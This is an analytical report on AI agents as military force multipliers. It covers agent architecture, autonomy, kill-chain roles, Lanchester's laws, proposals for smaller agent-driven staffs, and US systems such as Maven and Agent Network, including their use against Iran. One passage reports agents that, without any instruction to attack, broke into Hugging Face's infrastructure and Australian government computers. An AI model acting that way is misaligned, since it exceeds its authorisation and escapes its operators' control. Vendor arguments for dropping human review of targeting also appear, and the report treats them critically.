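# AI agents as military force multipliers: offensive and defensive uses and the risks of delegation

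## What an AI agent is and where it can act in a military operation

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps. At each step it chooses an action, carries it out with its tools and reads the result. The military agents discussed here run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Armed forces hope that agents will be a force multiplier, letting a force of a given size achieve more. The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) launched an AI strategy in January 2026 and made agents for battle management one of its seven flagship projects, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

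People use the word "agent" loosely. Defense One (2026) described an agent as an AI entity that performs tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search, but a scheduled search alone doesn't involve choosing a next step. Sellers have reasons to stretch the word further. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of several thousand vendors claiming to sell agents actually did.

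### The parts of an agent

Suppose a bridge closes overnight and a supply officer types an instruction to get fuel to the two battalions east of the river by evening and keep the tankers off the road the ambulances use. The instruction doesn't specify a route, quantities or a timetable.

The language model receives the officer's instructions with a list of tools: a road map with load limits, a database of fuel stocks, the battalions' status reports and a form for movement orders. The model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, for example for the load limit of every crossing within fifty kilometres. An ordinary program, the control loop, recognises the request, runs the query and adds the answer to the model's next input. The model first proposes a ford to the south, but a check against the map shows that the ford bears twenty tonnes, and a full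 tanker weighs thirty. The control loop returns that result, and the model proposes a bridge to the north, which adds three hours. A query about remaining stocks shows that one battalion will run out of fuel first, so the model splits the delivery in two. The cycle of planning, acting and checking stops when the plan meets the officer's conditions or when the agent sends the officer a question.

The remaining part is memory. The agent keeps a running record of queries and answers only until the task ends, but it can store some information for longer. If it stores the ford's load limit, next week's officer can use it, which saves time unless engineers have reinforced the ford in the meantime and the limit is out of date.

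*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same parts for a headquarters and adds two that the fuel example leaves implicit: an interface through which an operator can direct and override the agent, and further agents that take on subtasks, such as working out stocks or planning routes. It also distinguishes three levels that are easily confused. The model interprets and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, tools and control loop. The deployed system is the agents together with the people and organisation around them. A fault can occur at any level. For example, an agent with a sound model can still send fuel to the wrong place if its stock database is out of date.

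Armies had planning software long before language models. Rickli and Knappe cite the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System, which US forces have used since the First Gulf War, and a large 1997 simulation with software-driven forces. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that language models differ from these older systems, whose developers had to anticipate every goal and program it in advance. A commander could set an alert for anything crossing a perimeter, but could not say mid-operation that a hostage might be in one of the trucks and ask which one. A language model can turn that request directly into searches. Davidovic infers this from how the software works, without field results, and notes that it is unclear how far any military has got with such uses.

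### Autonomy and agency

Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy from agency, and much of the confusion about military AI comes from treating them as the same thing. Autonomy is the ability to act and decide independently. Agency is the degree to which a system can adapt its way to a goal in a complex environment with limited direct supervision. They break agency into four components: how complex the environment is, how complex the goal is, how far the system executes on its own, and how well it adapts. Agency requires some autonomy, but an autonomous system need not be agentic.

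A sea mine is a clear example of autonomy with almost no agency. Once a crew has laid it, it may sit for years without further human involvement. But all it can do is explode when a hull touches it or when a ship's magnetic field or noise crosses a threshold. If that fails, it has no other way to damage the ship.

The automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles are a little closer to being agents. The crew switches such a gun to automatic because a missile may leave only seconds to respond. The radar then picks out objects whose speed and course match stored criteria, and the gun fires, correcting its aim as it goes. That correction is a sort of adaptation, but the goal, the method and the criteria stay as the engineers set them.

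A chatbot that drafts orders can handle a far messier problem than the gun can, since a good operations order has to reconcile terrain, timing and the habits of several units. But it can do almost nothing independently, because it waits for each prompt and its draft changes nothing until a person sends it. The same model becomes an agent when it is given tools and a control loop, so the line between the two is thin in practice. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offers all three million of its personnel a way to build "custom AI assistants" that perform multi-step tasks. Some of these will be agents, and others will be chatbots with a fixed checklist.

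An agent can also task sensors. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains the shared map of a naval task group by finding where the map is weakest and querying whichever ship, aircraft or allied network can best fill the gap. It carries no weapon and may never propose a strike. Yet it has far more agency than the agents in the other three cases, because it keeps choosing what to look at next, and what it does not look at may never reach the commander.

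Agency is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a system can do by itself. The mine sinks ships, while the sensor agent only moves information around, though it may shape many later decisions. High scores on the four components also do not mean that a machine has purposes of its own. Rickli and Knappe stress that people set the broad goals of today's agents and determine their environments, and they describe the relationship as delegation.

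### Where an agent can inform, recommend, task or act

Two other labels describe where a system's output goes. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Neither definition requires a language model or a planning cycle, so the missile-defence gun is an autonomous weapon system even though it contains no AI agent, and a spreadsheet that ranks convoys by urgency is a decision-support system.

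The same agent can move between decision support and an autonomous weapon system. Take an agent that combines radar, drone video and intercepted radio into a single picture and matches each target to an available weapon. It is decision support if an officer accepts or rejects its output on a screen. If someone removes that step and connects the output to the launchers, the agent becomes the selecting part of an autonomous weapon system, even though its model, memory and control loop haven't changed. The fuel agent presents the same choice with lower stakes, since its movement orders can either wait in a drafts folder or go to the drivers.

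Products already on sale can both advise and act. Davidovic describes Lattice, a battle-management platform from the US firm Anduril, which combines sensor data, recommends actions such as sending a drone for a closer look, and can task connected machines, including autonomous weapons. She finds no public evidence that it is built around a language-model agent. By contrast, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), an unbuilt design for the Brazilian armed forces, limits agents to a decision-support layer and leaves the highest-impact decisions to people.

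Rickli and Knappe write that nobody has yet documented a "fully" autonomous weapon system. They mean a weapon that combines every autonomous feature, including finding its own way and searching for targets. This is a much stricter standard than the definition above, so their claim is consistent with ships having used automatic defences for decades.

Soldiers and analysts mostly use two diagrams to describe where an agent acts in an operation. The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding whether to strike, striking it and assessing the result. The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) comes from the American military theorist John Boyd and applies to any contest, including supply problems as well as strikes. Observing means gathering information, which orienting then interprets in light of experience and context. Boyd argued that the side that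 completes the loop faster gains an advantage because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

An agent can do four kinds of thing along the way. It informs when it reports what is there, and it recommends when it proposes a choice. It tasks when it directs a sensor, a machine or another agent. It acts when it produces the effect itself, whether by firing a weapon or, in a cyber operation, by disabling a computer. Here is how those look at each step of a strike:

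| Kill-chain step | OODA phase | Agent informs or recommends | Agent tasks or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Observe | Flags vehicles in drone video | Sends a drone where coverage is thin |
| Identify | Orient | Reconciles a patrol's report with a radar track | Queries a second sensor |
| Track | Observe, orient | Warns that a position is out of date | Passes the target from one sensor to the next |
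| Decide | Decide | Ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each | Selects the target |
| Strike | Act | Drafts the order to fire | Releases the weapon |
| Assess | Observe again | Compares images from before and after | Orders another pass, or begins a second strike |

An agent that does what the right-hand column describes in the "decide" and "strike" rows is part of an autonomous weapon system. The classification is less settled for the rows above them. An agent that sends a drone to look at a road without a person's approval goes beyond decision support in the strict sense, but it doesn't use a weapon.

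Both diagrams are incomplete. Richard and colleagues observe that the OODA loop traces the steps of a single decision-maker and omits the limits on who may authorise what, the dealings between levels of command, and the flow of information among them. They prefer to ask who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An agent changes all of these at once, often without anyone in the organisation having chosen to change them. For example, the naval sensor agent has taken over from a watch officer the right to decide which gap in the map matters most, and the kill chain does not show this transfer.

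With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A supply officer who signs every movement order is in the loop, while one who watches the tankers on a map and can recall them is on the loop. If the officer is distracted or the radio link fails, the tankers wait for approval in the first arrangement but keep moving in the second.

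The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to an action rather than to a whole system. An agent might redirect drones under loose supervision but still need human approval for every strike. The Department of War says that Agent Network, the flagship project it launched in June 2026, "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but the same agents continuously scan intelligence systems and turn the findings into options. A person is in the loop for the strike, and at most on the loop for the scanning that determines which options appear. Davidovic argues that nobody can supervise such scanning in real time without another AI tool in between, and so doubts that human judgment remains part of the process.

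### The GCSP's three functions and three grades

In an April 2026 survey of the field, Rickli and Knappe sort military uses of agents by function. As an analytical enabler, an agent improves what a headquarters knows and plans. As a force multiplier, it adds to what forces can do, for instance through weapons, defensive patrols, military software and cyber operations. As a disruptor, it changes how wars are fought, as swarms (groups of uncrewed machines that coordinate among themselves) might. The categories overlap, and cyber attacks appear under both force multiplier and disruptor. Rickli and Knappe class planning agents as analytical enablers, although one that lets the same staff do twice the work also multiplies force in the ordinary sense.

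They then grade each use by how close it is:

| Grade | Analytical enabler | Force multiplier | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Some capabilities in controlled and experimental settings | Partially autonomous cyber attacks | Malware with limited ability to change tactics |
| Plausible in one to three years | Better situational awareness, decision support, automated planning, wargaming | Autonomous military coding; fully autonomous cyber attacks | Autonomous influence operations |
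| Speculative, beyond three years | None listed | Agent-driven weapons operating end to end; physical defence by agents; human-machine teams in combat | Fully adaptive malware; decentralised swarms; agent-enabled biological risks |

These are two analysts' judgments, and one is already out of date. In April, Rickli and Knappe wrote that nobody had reported a cyber attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. By October, Help Net Security was reporting that agents with no instruction to attack anything had breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broken into Australian government computers. The forecast of "one to three years" was therefore too slow for agents carrying out an intrusion by themselves. A commander, however, needs an agent that enters one network and leaves the neighbouring ones alone, and a break-in that nobody ordered is evidence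 that agents can get into networks without being under their operators' control.

The grade for decision support has also slipped, at least for routine work. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, says in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* that an agent soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division helped develop cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The figure is his own, and his team built the tool. Closer to the fighting, the US Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with their commanders, according to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of a US audit. It is hard to tell how common such projects are, because the 378 Pentagon AI uses reported as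 of February in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, include AI of every kind.

Rickli and Knappe place adaptive malware more than three years off, but Help Net Security describes documents in which the Army already seeks an agent that can enter an enemy network, copy itself to nearby machines, disable its target and then erase itself. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists.

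## What "force multiplier" means and how its size can be estimated

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in Citizendium's *Force multiplier*, define a force multiplier as a capability that "significantly increases the combat potential" of the force employing it and so makes the mission more likely to succeed. This definition gives no way to measure the increase. Wikipedia's *Force multiplication* measures it by how many times larger a force would have to be to get the same result without the aid. If troops with satellite navigation do what would otherwise take five times as many troops, the multiplier is five.

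Koerner, of the US Naval War College, complains in *Constant Multiplication of "Force Multiplier"* that the term has come to mean little more than "useful thing". He cites a writer who called Japanese forces a multiplier for American ones, although extra forces add strength rather than multiply it. In one of his two contrasting examples of actual multiplication, Colonel Trevor Dupuy built a model that predicted the results of land battles from weapons, terrain and mission. Some national armies consistently did better than the model predicted and others worse, so Dupuy multiplied each army's strength by a fixed factor to account for training, morale and whatever else he had left out. Estimating such a factor requires a long record of battles, and the result combines the effects of everything the model omits. Even with such a record for forces that use AI agents, it would be hard to separate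 the agents' effect from that of better officers.

Koerner's other case is the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. The Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal concluded that American aircraft must have joined the Israeli attack, because he thought Israel had too few planes to fly so many missions. He had assumed that each plane spent about four hours on the ground between missions, but Israeli crews refuelled and rearmed it in 15 minutes. The turnaround was sixteen times as fast as he had assumed, but the gain in missions was smaller. Assuming a mission lasted an hour, the full cycle took an hour and a quarter instead of five hours, so each plane could fly four times as often.

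### Four effects under one name

People who call AI agents force multipliers usually mean one of four effects.

Faster decisions shorten the time between learning something and ordering a response. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a sales page from a US company that builds agent systems for the Department of War, promises decisions in minutes instead of days. That speed helps only if the decision was holding up the response, and a ship that needs two days to arrive gains little from an order issued an hour sooner.

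The second effect is that each operator can control more machines. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) claims that one operator with agents can direct dozens of drones, decoys and electronic-warfare devices. This would greatly help a force that has more drones than pilots, but not one that is short of drones.

Better accuracy means that more shots hit what they are aimed at and that more of the hits are on the right target. If the share of shells that hit rises from 40% to 80%, the same stock of ammunition destroys twice as much. But if an agent picks the wrong building, a more accurate shell is more likely to hit it.

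Finally, an agent may let fewer staff do the same work. For example, the sponsor of the 101st Airborne Division's cyber agent says it saves 85 hours on one task, but the division becomes stronger only if its soldiers use those hours for work that would otherwise go undone.

A gain in one of these doesn't imply a gain in the others, and the gains don't always multiply. An artillery battery that doubles both its rate of fire and its hit rate needs twice the ammunition to destroy four times as much.

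### Lanchester's laws

How much a multiplier is worth in a fight depends on how the two sides inflict losses. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and, independently, M. Osipov in Russia wrote equations for this. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, α the number of enemy units that one unit of A can knock out per hour, and β the same for one unit of B. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

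dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the fight. The two sides are evenly matched when αA² = βB² at the start. With 100 units against 200, the squares are 10,000 and 40,000, so each of the 100 must be four times as effective as each opponent for the sides to be even. Under this rule, known as Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force fires more and spreads incoming fire over more units.

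The linear law describes two other kinds of fighting. In one, soldiers with spears fight one on one, so extra soldiers wait their turn. In the other, both sides fire blindly into an area, so a larger force has more guns but also presents more targets. Losses then depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. The constant quantity becomes αA − βB, and the 100 need to be only twice as effective.

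| Effectiveness of each of the 100 units | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the opponent's | The 200 win with 173 left | The 200 win with 100 left |
| Twice the opponent's | The 200 win with 141 left | Neither side wins |
| Four times the opponent's | Neither side wins | The 100 win with 50 left |

So "four times as effective" and "a multiplier of four" can be very different claims. Under the square law, making each unit four times as effective is equivalent to only doubling the size of the force. To match a force five times as large, as in the satellite-navigation example, each unit would have to be 25 times as effective. Drones count as units, so if each operator flies two instead of one, the side doubles its numbers, which is equivalent to making each drone four times as effective. In theory, this makes flying more drones per operator the most valuable of the four effects,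 provided that the side has the extra drones and each flies as well as it did with its own pilot.

The square law assumes that every unit is within range of every enemy, that each shooter disables one enemy at a time and switches at once to a live target, that effectiveness stays constant, and that both sides fight on without reinforcements. Real battles break all these assumptions. Hills hide units from each other, commanders hold back reserves, one shell can hit several vehicles, and units retreat or run out of ammunition. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws, which would require the 100 to be about 2.8 times as effective. In statistical studies of past battles, the initial ratio of forces predicts the winner poorly. The laws are more useful for working out what a claimed multiplier would have to achieve than for predicting a battle.

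They also leave out who shoots first. Koerner points out that firing first from long range may settle a fight if the weapons nearly always kill, but may matter little if they seldom do. Suppose two sides have 100 units each, and every unit fires one shot at a different enemy. If 90% of the shots kill, the side that fires first leaves only ten enemy units able to fire back, compared with 95 if 5% kill. Deciding two minutes sooner could win the fight in the first case but would barely affect it in the second.

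### Why a tenfold speed-up gives less than a tenfold gain

The Israeli ground crews worked sixteen times as fast, but their aircraft flew only about four times as often, because the flying still took as long as before. Headquarters face the same limit. In an illustration with invented figures, a targeting cycle takes 60 minutes: 10 to collect information, 40 to analyse it and write options, and 10 for human and legal review. An agent cuts the 40 minutes of analysis and writing to four.

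The cycle falls from 60 minutes to 24, which makes it 2.5 times as fast. Even an agent that needed no time would make the cycle only three times as fast, because 20 of the 60 minutes go to work the agent doesn't do. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Review took 17% of the old cycle and takes 42% of the new one, although the reviewers work as before. Collection also takes 42%, so cutting either step to one minute would save nine minutes. Review becomes the next step to cut because a commander can shorten it with an order, while faster collection may need more drones or satellites.

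Some advocates already argue for this. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post by Tadross and Jonker (2026) for their employer, Scale AI, says that having commanders review every packet of data creates a "fatal bottleneck". That might only mean that commanders shouldn't read raw data, but Scale AI's longer paper proposes to stop requiring approval for every action. An essay in Small Wars Journal about hypothetical armies with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any mental task) claims that the side that slows down to let humans intervene will lose its forces, though it still leaves the decision to start a war to people.

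The 24-minute figure also assumes that the ten minutes of review are as useful as before. In the old cycle, analysts spent 40 minutes with the evidence and might notice a wrong map reference, so some of that time served as checking. If reviewers now need 20 minutes to make up for it, the cycle takes 34 minutes and the gain shrinks to about 1.8 times. The 24-minute figure also applies only to a single target. When work arrives continuously, a queue forms because the agent finishes a case every four minutes and the reviewers finish one every ten.

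### Proposals for smaller staffs

Most Western headquarters divide planning among numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions, an arrangement that goes back to Napoleon's army. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that this kind of staff is too large and too slow, and propose three smaller staffs built around agents.

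Their Networked Staff keeps the sections but reduces each to a few officers and an agent. The intelligence agent sends its estimate of what the enemy might do directly to the artillery agent, which checks possible targets against ammunition stocks, and officers review the results. In the Relational Staff, several groups of agents each write a complete plan, and the commander chooses between them. One plan might defend an area, for example, while another strikes first. This design needs the fewest people and depends most on the commander's judgment. In the Adaptive Staff, officers guide a planning agent, while operations agents check its drafts against supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely approach and send back corrections.

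In Jensen and Strohmeyer's report, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rated how three new staff designs would perform in three Chinese campaigns against Taiwan and US forces: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. The Adaptive Staff scored 4.39 on average, the Relational Staff 3.90 and the Networked Staff 3.59. Three workshops of about ten officers each discussed the models' answers. The differences between the scores are statistically significant, which means that the models' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, not that real headquarters would differ in the same way. Jensen and Strohmeyer also say that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger existing ones. The scores can't support that claim, because they compare the three new designs only with one another, and in the method the report describes, no staff of any size was timed as it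 planned. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and want the Pentagon to run wargames between competing staff designs.

A more concrete reason to shrink a headquarters is that a large one is easy to find and hit. Military Strategy Magazine mentions the need to spread out command posts so they survive, and it presents the case against Napoleonic staffs as a claim by researchers rather than settled fact.

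A small staff is also less able to cope when its agents fail. Suppose 20 officers with agents do the work of 100. If jamming cuts off the agents, those 20 must do the work of 100 by hand, and the headquarters is worse off than before it had agents. The title of RAND's *The force divisor*, a work on high-technology weapons, fits this case. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect Chinese forces to attack the links that connect staff to their agents, and they want officers who can take over when networks fail. Such officers would need the old staff's skills as well as the new ones.

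### The argument from decision advantage

The proposed staffs belong to a wider argument about "decision advantage", which both CSIS and Scale AI make. It has three premises:

1. Agents shorten the time a commander needs to reach a decision.
2. The side that decides sooner wins.
3. An opponent who knows this will not attack.

CSIS and Scale AI are not independent of each other here. According to *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of its report, Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the research. The researchers used Scale AI's software. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) disclose that two of them are Scale AI executives with a commercial interest in the subject.

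**Agents shorten decisions.** This premise has the best support, at least for parts of the work. Scale AI says that planning for a whole theatre of war can take two years. Its prototype Thunderforge, which US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific are testing, is meant to let planners generate and simulate options quickly. Measured planning times from a real headquarters would be much better evidence than this stated aim.

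In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, written at the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) reply that commercial software firms prize "velocity", and argue that an armed force which adopts their products may let speed crowd out testing and ethical judgment. This would affect measurements of the gain as well as safety. If a headquarters saves an hour by dropping a check, that hour shouldn't be credited to the agent, because the headquarters could have dropped the check without one. Scale AI accepts that commanders need "justifiable confidence" in what agents produce, and that standard measures of agents' reliability are immature. Until those measures improve, nobody can tell a commander how much checking it is safe to drop.

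**Faster decisions help more when forces can act on them quickly.** Scale AI compares decision advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. The comparison leaves out the time needed to carry out an order, which may be a day for a brigade. The company's historical example is stronger because faster information directly put aircraft in the right place. In 1940, British fighters had too little fuel to search for bombers themselves, so headquarters combined radar reports into one picture and used it to direct them.

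Scale AI's example from Ukraine is more mixed. It credits Ukraine with fielding new technology faster than Russia can develop countermeasures, and describes the result as essentially frozen front lines. Holding off a stronger enemy is a real achievement, but it falls well short of the decisive victory Scale AI promises. Targeting rates, such as those reported from the Iran war, can't show whether the technology brings such a victory either, because they measure a headquarters' output rather than its progress towards winning.

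A slower decision is sometimes better. Annett and Giordano hold that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace. Jensen and Strohmeyer give the supporting example of Soviet submarine commanders who showed restraint during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They call the Relational Staff's human decision-makers an "irreplaceable safeguard" in the early days of a blockade, but still prefer the Adaptive Staff overall.

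The opponent can also speed up. Jensen and colleagues put traditional Western decision cycles at 24 to 72 hours. Suppose one side takes 24 hours and the other takes 72. The faster side has a two-day lead, long enough to move a brigade. If both adopt agents and become ten times as fast, they take 2.4 and 7.2 hours. The faster side still decides three times as quickly, but its lead is now under five hours, which may be too short to move the brigade. Both sides also have only a tenth of the time for checking.

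Jensen and colleagues answer that moving first will be "overwhelmingly decisive", because whoever falls behind may never catch up. Yet Scale AI also warns that China is already racing to build similar systems and that America's chance to gain an advantage is closing fast. The closer China is, the shorter any American lead will be. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, add that such competition makes institutions less willing to evaluate their systems thoroughly. Each side then has reason to check less as the other speeds up, and their systems may react to each other faster than anyone can follow.

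Scale AI argues that an enemy will hesitate to attack if it knows that US forces see more clearly and adapt faster. Jensen and colleagues similarly expect enemy planners to doubt their own plans. This deterrence works only if the enemy believes US forces have the advantage. Unlike an aircraft carrier, a faster planning process is mostly invisible, and demonstrating it could reveal how to defeat it. An enemy with its own agents may also conclude that it is faster.

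Even an enemy who believes in the American advantage could attack the system that provides it rather than hold back. Jensen and Strohmeyer say that Chinese doctrine already aims to paralyse US decision networks with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes, and that dependence on AI gives those attacks more targets.

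## Agents in headquarters: intelligence, planning and target selection

The deterrence that CSIS and Scale AI hope for depends on faster decisions, which have to come from ordinary staff work. A headquarters scans incoming reports, combines them into one picture, drafts courses of action (candidate plans for the commander), tests them and presents those that pass as options. US forces are using or testing software at each step, though much of it isn't agentic.

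### From three trucks to a list of options

Suppose a drone films three trucks under netting near a port, and that night a radio operator intercepts a message about a delivery on the coast. In a headquarters without agents, the video and the message go into separate queues, and two analysts may reach them hours apart. An agent can process both as they arrive and raise an alert. The analyst then spends less time reading and more time telling the agent what matters and deciding which alerts to pursue. Tadross and Jonker describe a more active version that Scale AI is developing, in which the agent immediately points a better sensor at the spot where a crude one detected something odd.

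Next, someone has to work out whether these trucks are the ones a satellite photographed yesterday. Officers used to do this by telephone and with symbols on a map. Fusion software matches reports by time, place and vehicle type, and draws one symbol for those that match. The officer's remaining job is to question the match, which is difficult because a symbol based on one old report can look the same as one based on five fresh ones.

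A staff short of time might then write two or three courses of action: destroy the trucks, follow them to see where they go, or block the road. An agent can write dozens, while the planners set the conditions and throw out what won't work. The US Army's research laboratory is developing COA-GPT, an experimental planner of this kind that lets officers show agents what they intend by drawing on a shared map. According to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an Army press release, the laboratory took it to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the release gives no measurements.

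Officers traditionally test a draft plan by playing it through against colleagues who act as the enemy. They can also run it in a computer simulation, but specialists need weeks to code a scenario. Agents can do that in hours, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest relaying a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book. Tadross and Jonker want agents to run thousands of simulations overnight. Planners would then have to check the simulation's assumptions, such as how often the enemy's missiles hit, because a wrong one would affect every run.

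Finally, the commander chooses a plan. Officers used to argue over a few options for days before presenting them. When agents give the commander a ranked list with reasons instead, the officers may know the plans little better than the commander does.

### What US headquarters use

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy names seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge is for trying out new ways of fighting with AI, Agent Network is for battle management, and Ender's Foundry is for simulation. Open Arsenal draws on intelligence to speed up weapons development, and Project Grant draws on it to plan deterrence. GenAI.mil gives personnel access to commercial language models, and Enterprise Agents is meant to automate office work.

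Only some of the software that matters to a headquarters comes from this list, and it is at very different stages:

| System | Work in a headquarters | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Fuses data and supports targeting | In service |
| Transportation Command's tools inside Maven | Summarise events, track fuel and munitions | In service, with about half of the first batch kept |
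| GenAI.mil | Chatbots and simple agents for staff work | In service |
| Thunderforge | Drafts and simulates plans | Prototype at two commands |
| Agent Network | Scans intelligence and proposes options | Launched in June, with testing to continue during fielding |
| COA-GPT | Drafts courses of action | Experiment |

Maven, made by the US firm Palantir, is the furthest along. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a "program of record", with a settled place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Most of what Maven does requires no agent. An article reposted on SoylentNews describes image-recognition software that draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines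 around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a separate tool that proposes a weapon for each target.

Agents do run inside Maven, however, and the best-documented ones in a wartime headquarters helped with cargo transport. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, US Transportation Command put data scientists on its operations floor and gave them 24 hours to build a first version of whatever the staff asked for. The command's chief AI officer described the results in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, the command built about 33 tools in two weeks, some of them agents, and roughly half remain in use. One tool summarises the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used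 to take four or five people hours. The same official had said in July that agents assessed alternative airfields after Spain blocked access to its own.

All these figures come from the official in charge, and nobody outside the command has confirmed them. Still, a cargo summary is easy to check against the flight records, and the staff presumably kept the tools that worked, since they dropped about half.

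Agent Network is much newer. The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, lists the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners, and Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, as suppliers. MeriTalk reported that the first uses would include "predictive targeting". The Department says a commander makes every choice of target, but this would still allow the agents to rank targets and recommend a strike. Whether approving such a list amounts to real control is a separate question. The Department promises options "within seconds", but the announcement includes no test results.

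Thunderforge belongs to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. It comes closest to covering the sequence from drafting to simulation, but almost all the evidence about it is from its supplier, Scale AI. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is mainly for everyday staff work.

A shortage of secure computing power may limit how fast these uses spread. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres.

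### Other armed forces

According to an article on SoylentNews, the United States used Maven in 2022 to supply target coordinates to Ukraine, and NATO bought a version of it in March 2025. Ukraine's own Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one shared map, which is data fusion and doesn't need an agent.

Lavender, the best-known Israeli system, isn't a language-model agent either. It scores people by statistical patterns in data about them and doesn't plan. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts. Lavender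 produced names faster than officers could examine them, and a planning agent could do the same with targets.

Evidence from China consists mostly of research papers and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers thought human planners would need 48 hours for the same work. The figures are the researchers' own, and they don't show that a Chinese headquarters uses the system.

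### A language model in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a March report by The Washington Post that Maven, with built-in AI technology, was generating and prioritising targets. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, identifies the language model inside Maven as Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. She writes that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for striking them.

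That would make Claude a decision-support tool, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The published accounts don't show how often officers changed the model's ranking. Claude had a large influence on which sites the missiles hit first if officers usually accepted the ranking, but much less if they reworked it each time.

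It is also unclear how much of the thousand to credit to AI of any kind. Central Command needed aircraft and missiles as well as a target list, and some entries on the list were years old. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told the same conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He did not estimate how many they would have struck without it.

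O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Cooper was saying the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively closed to shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Stanley came close to agreeing, saying that the department had underestimated how long wars last and was not good at connecting its supply chains to the fighting.

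### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Much of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, in an account that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

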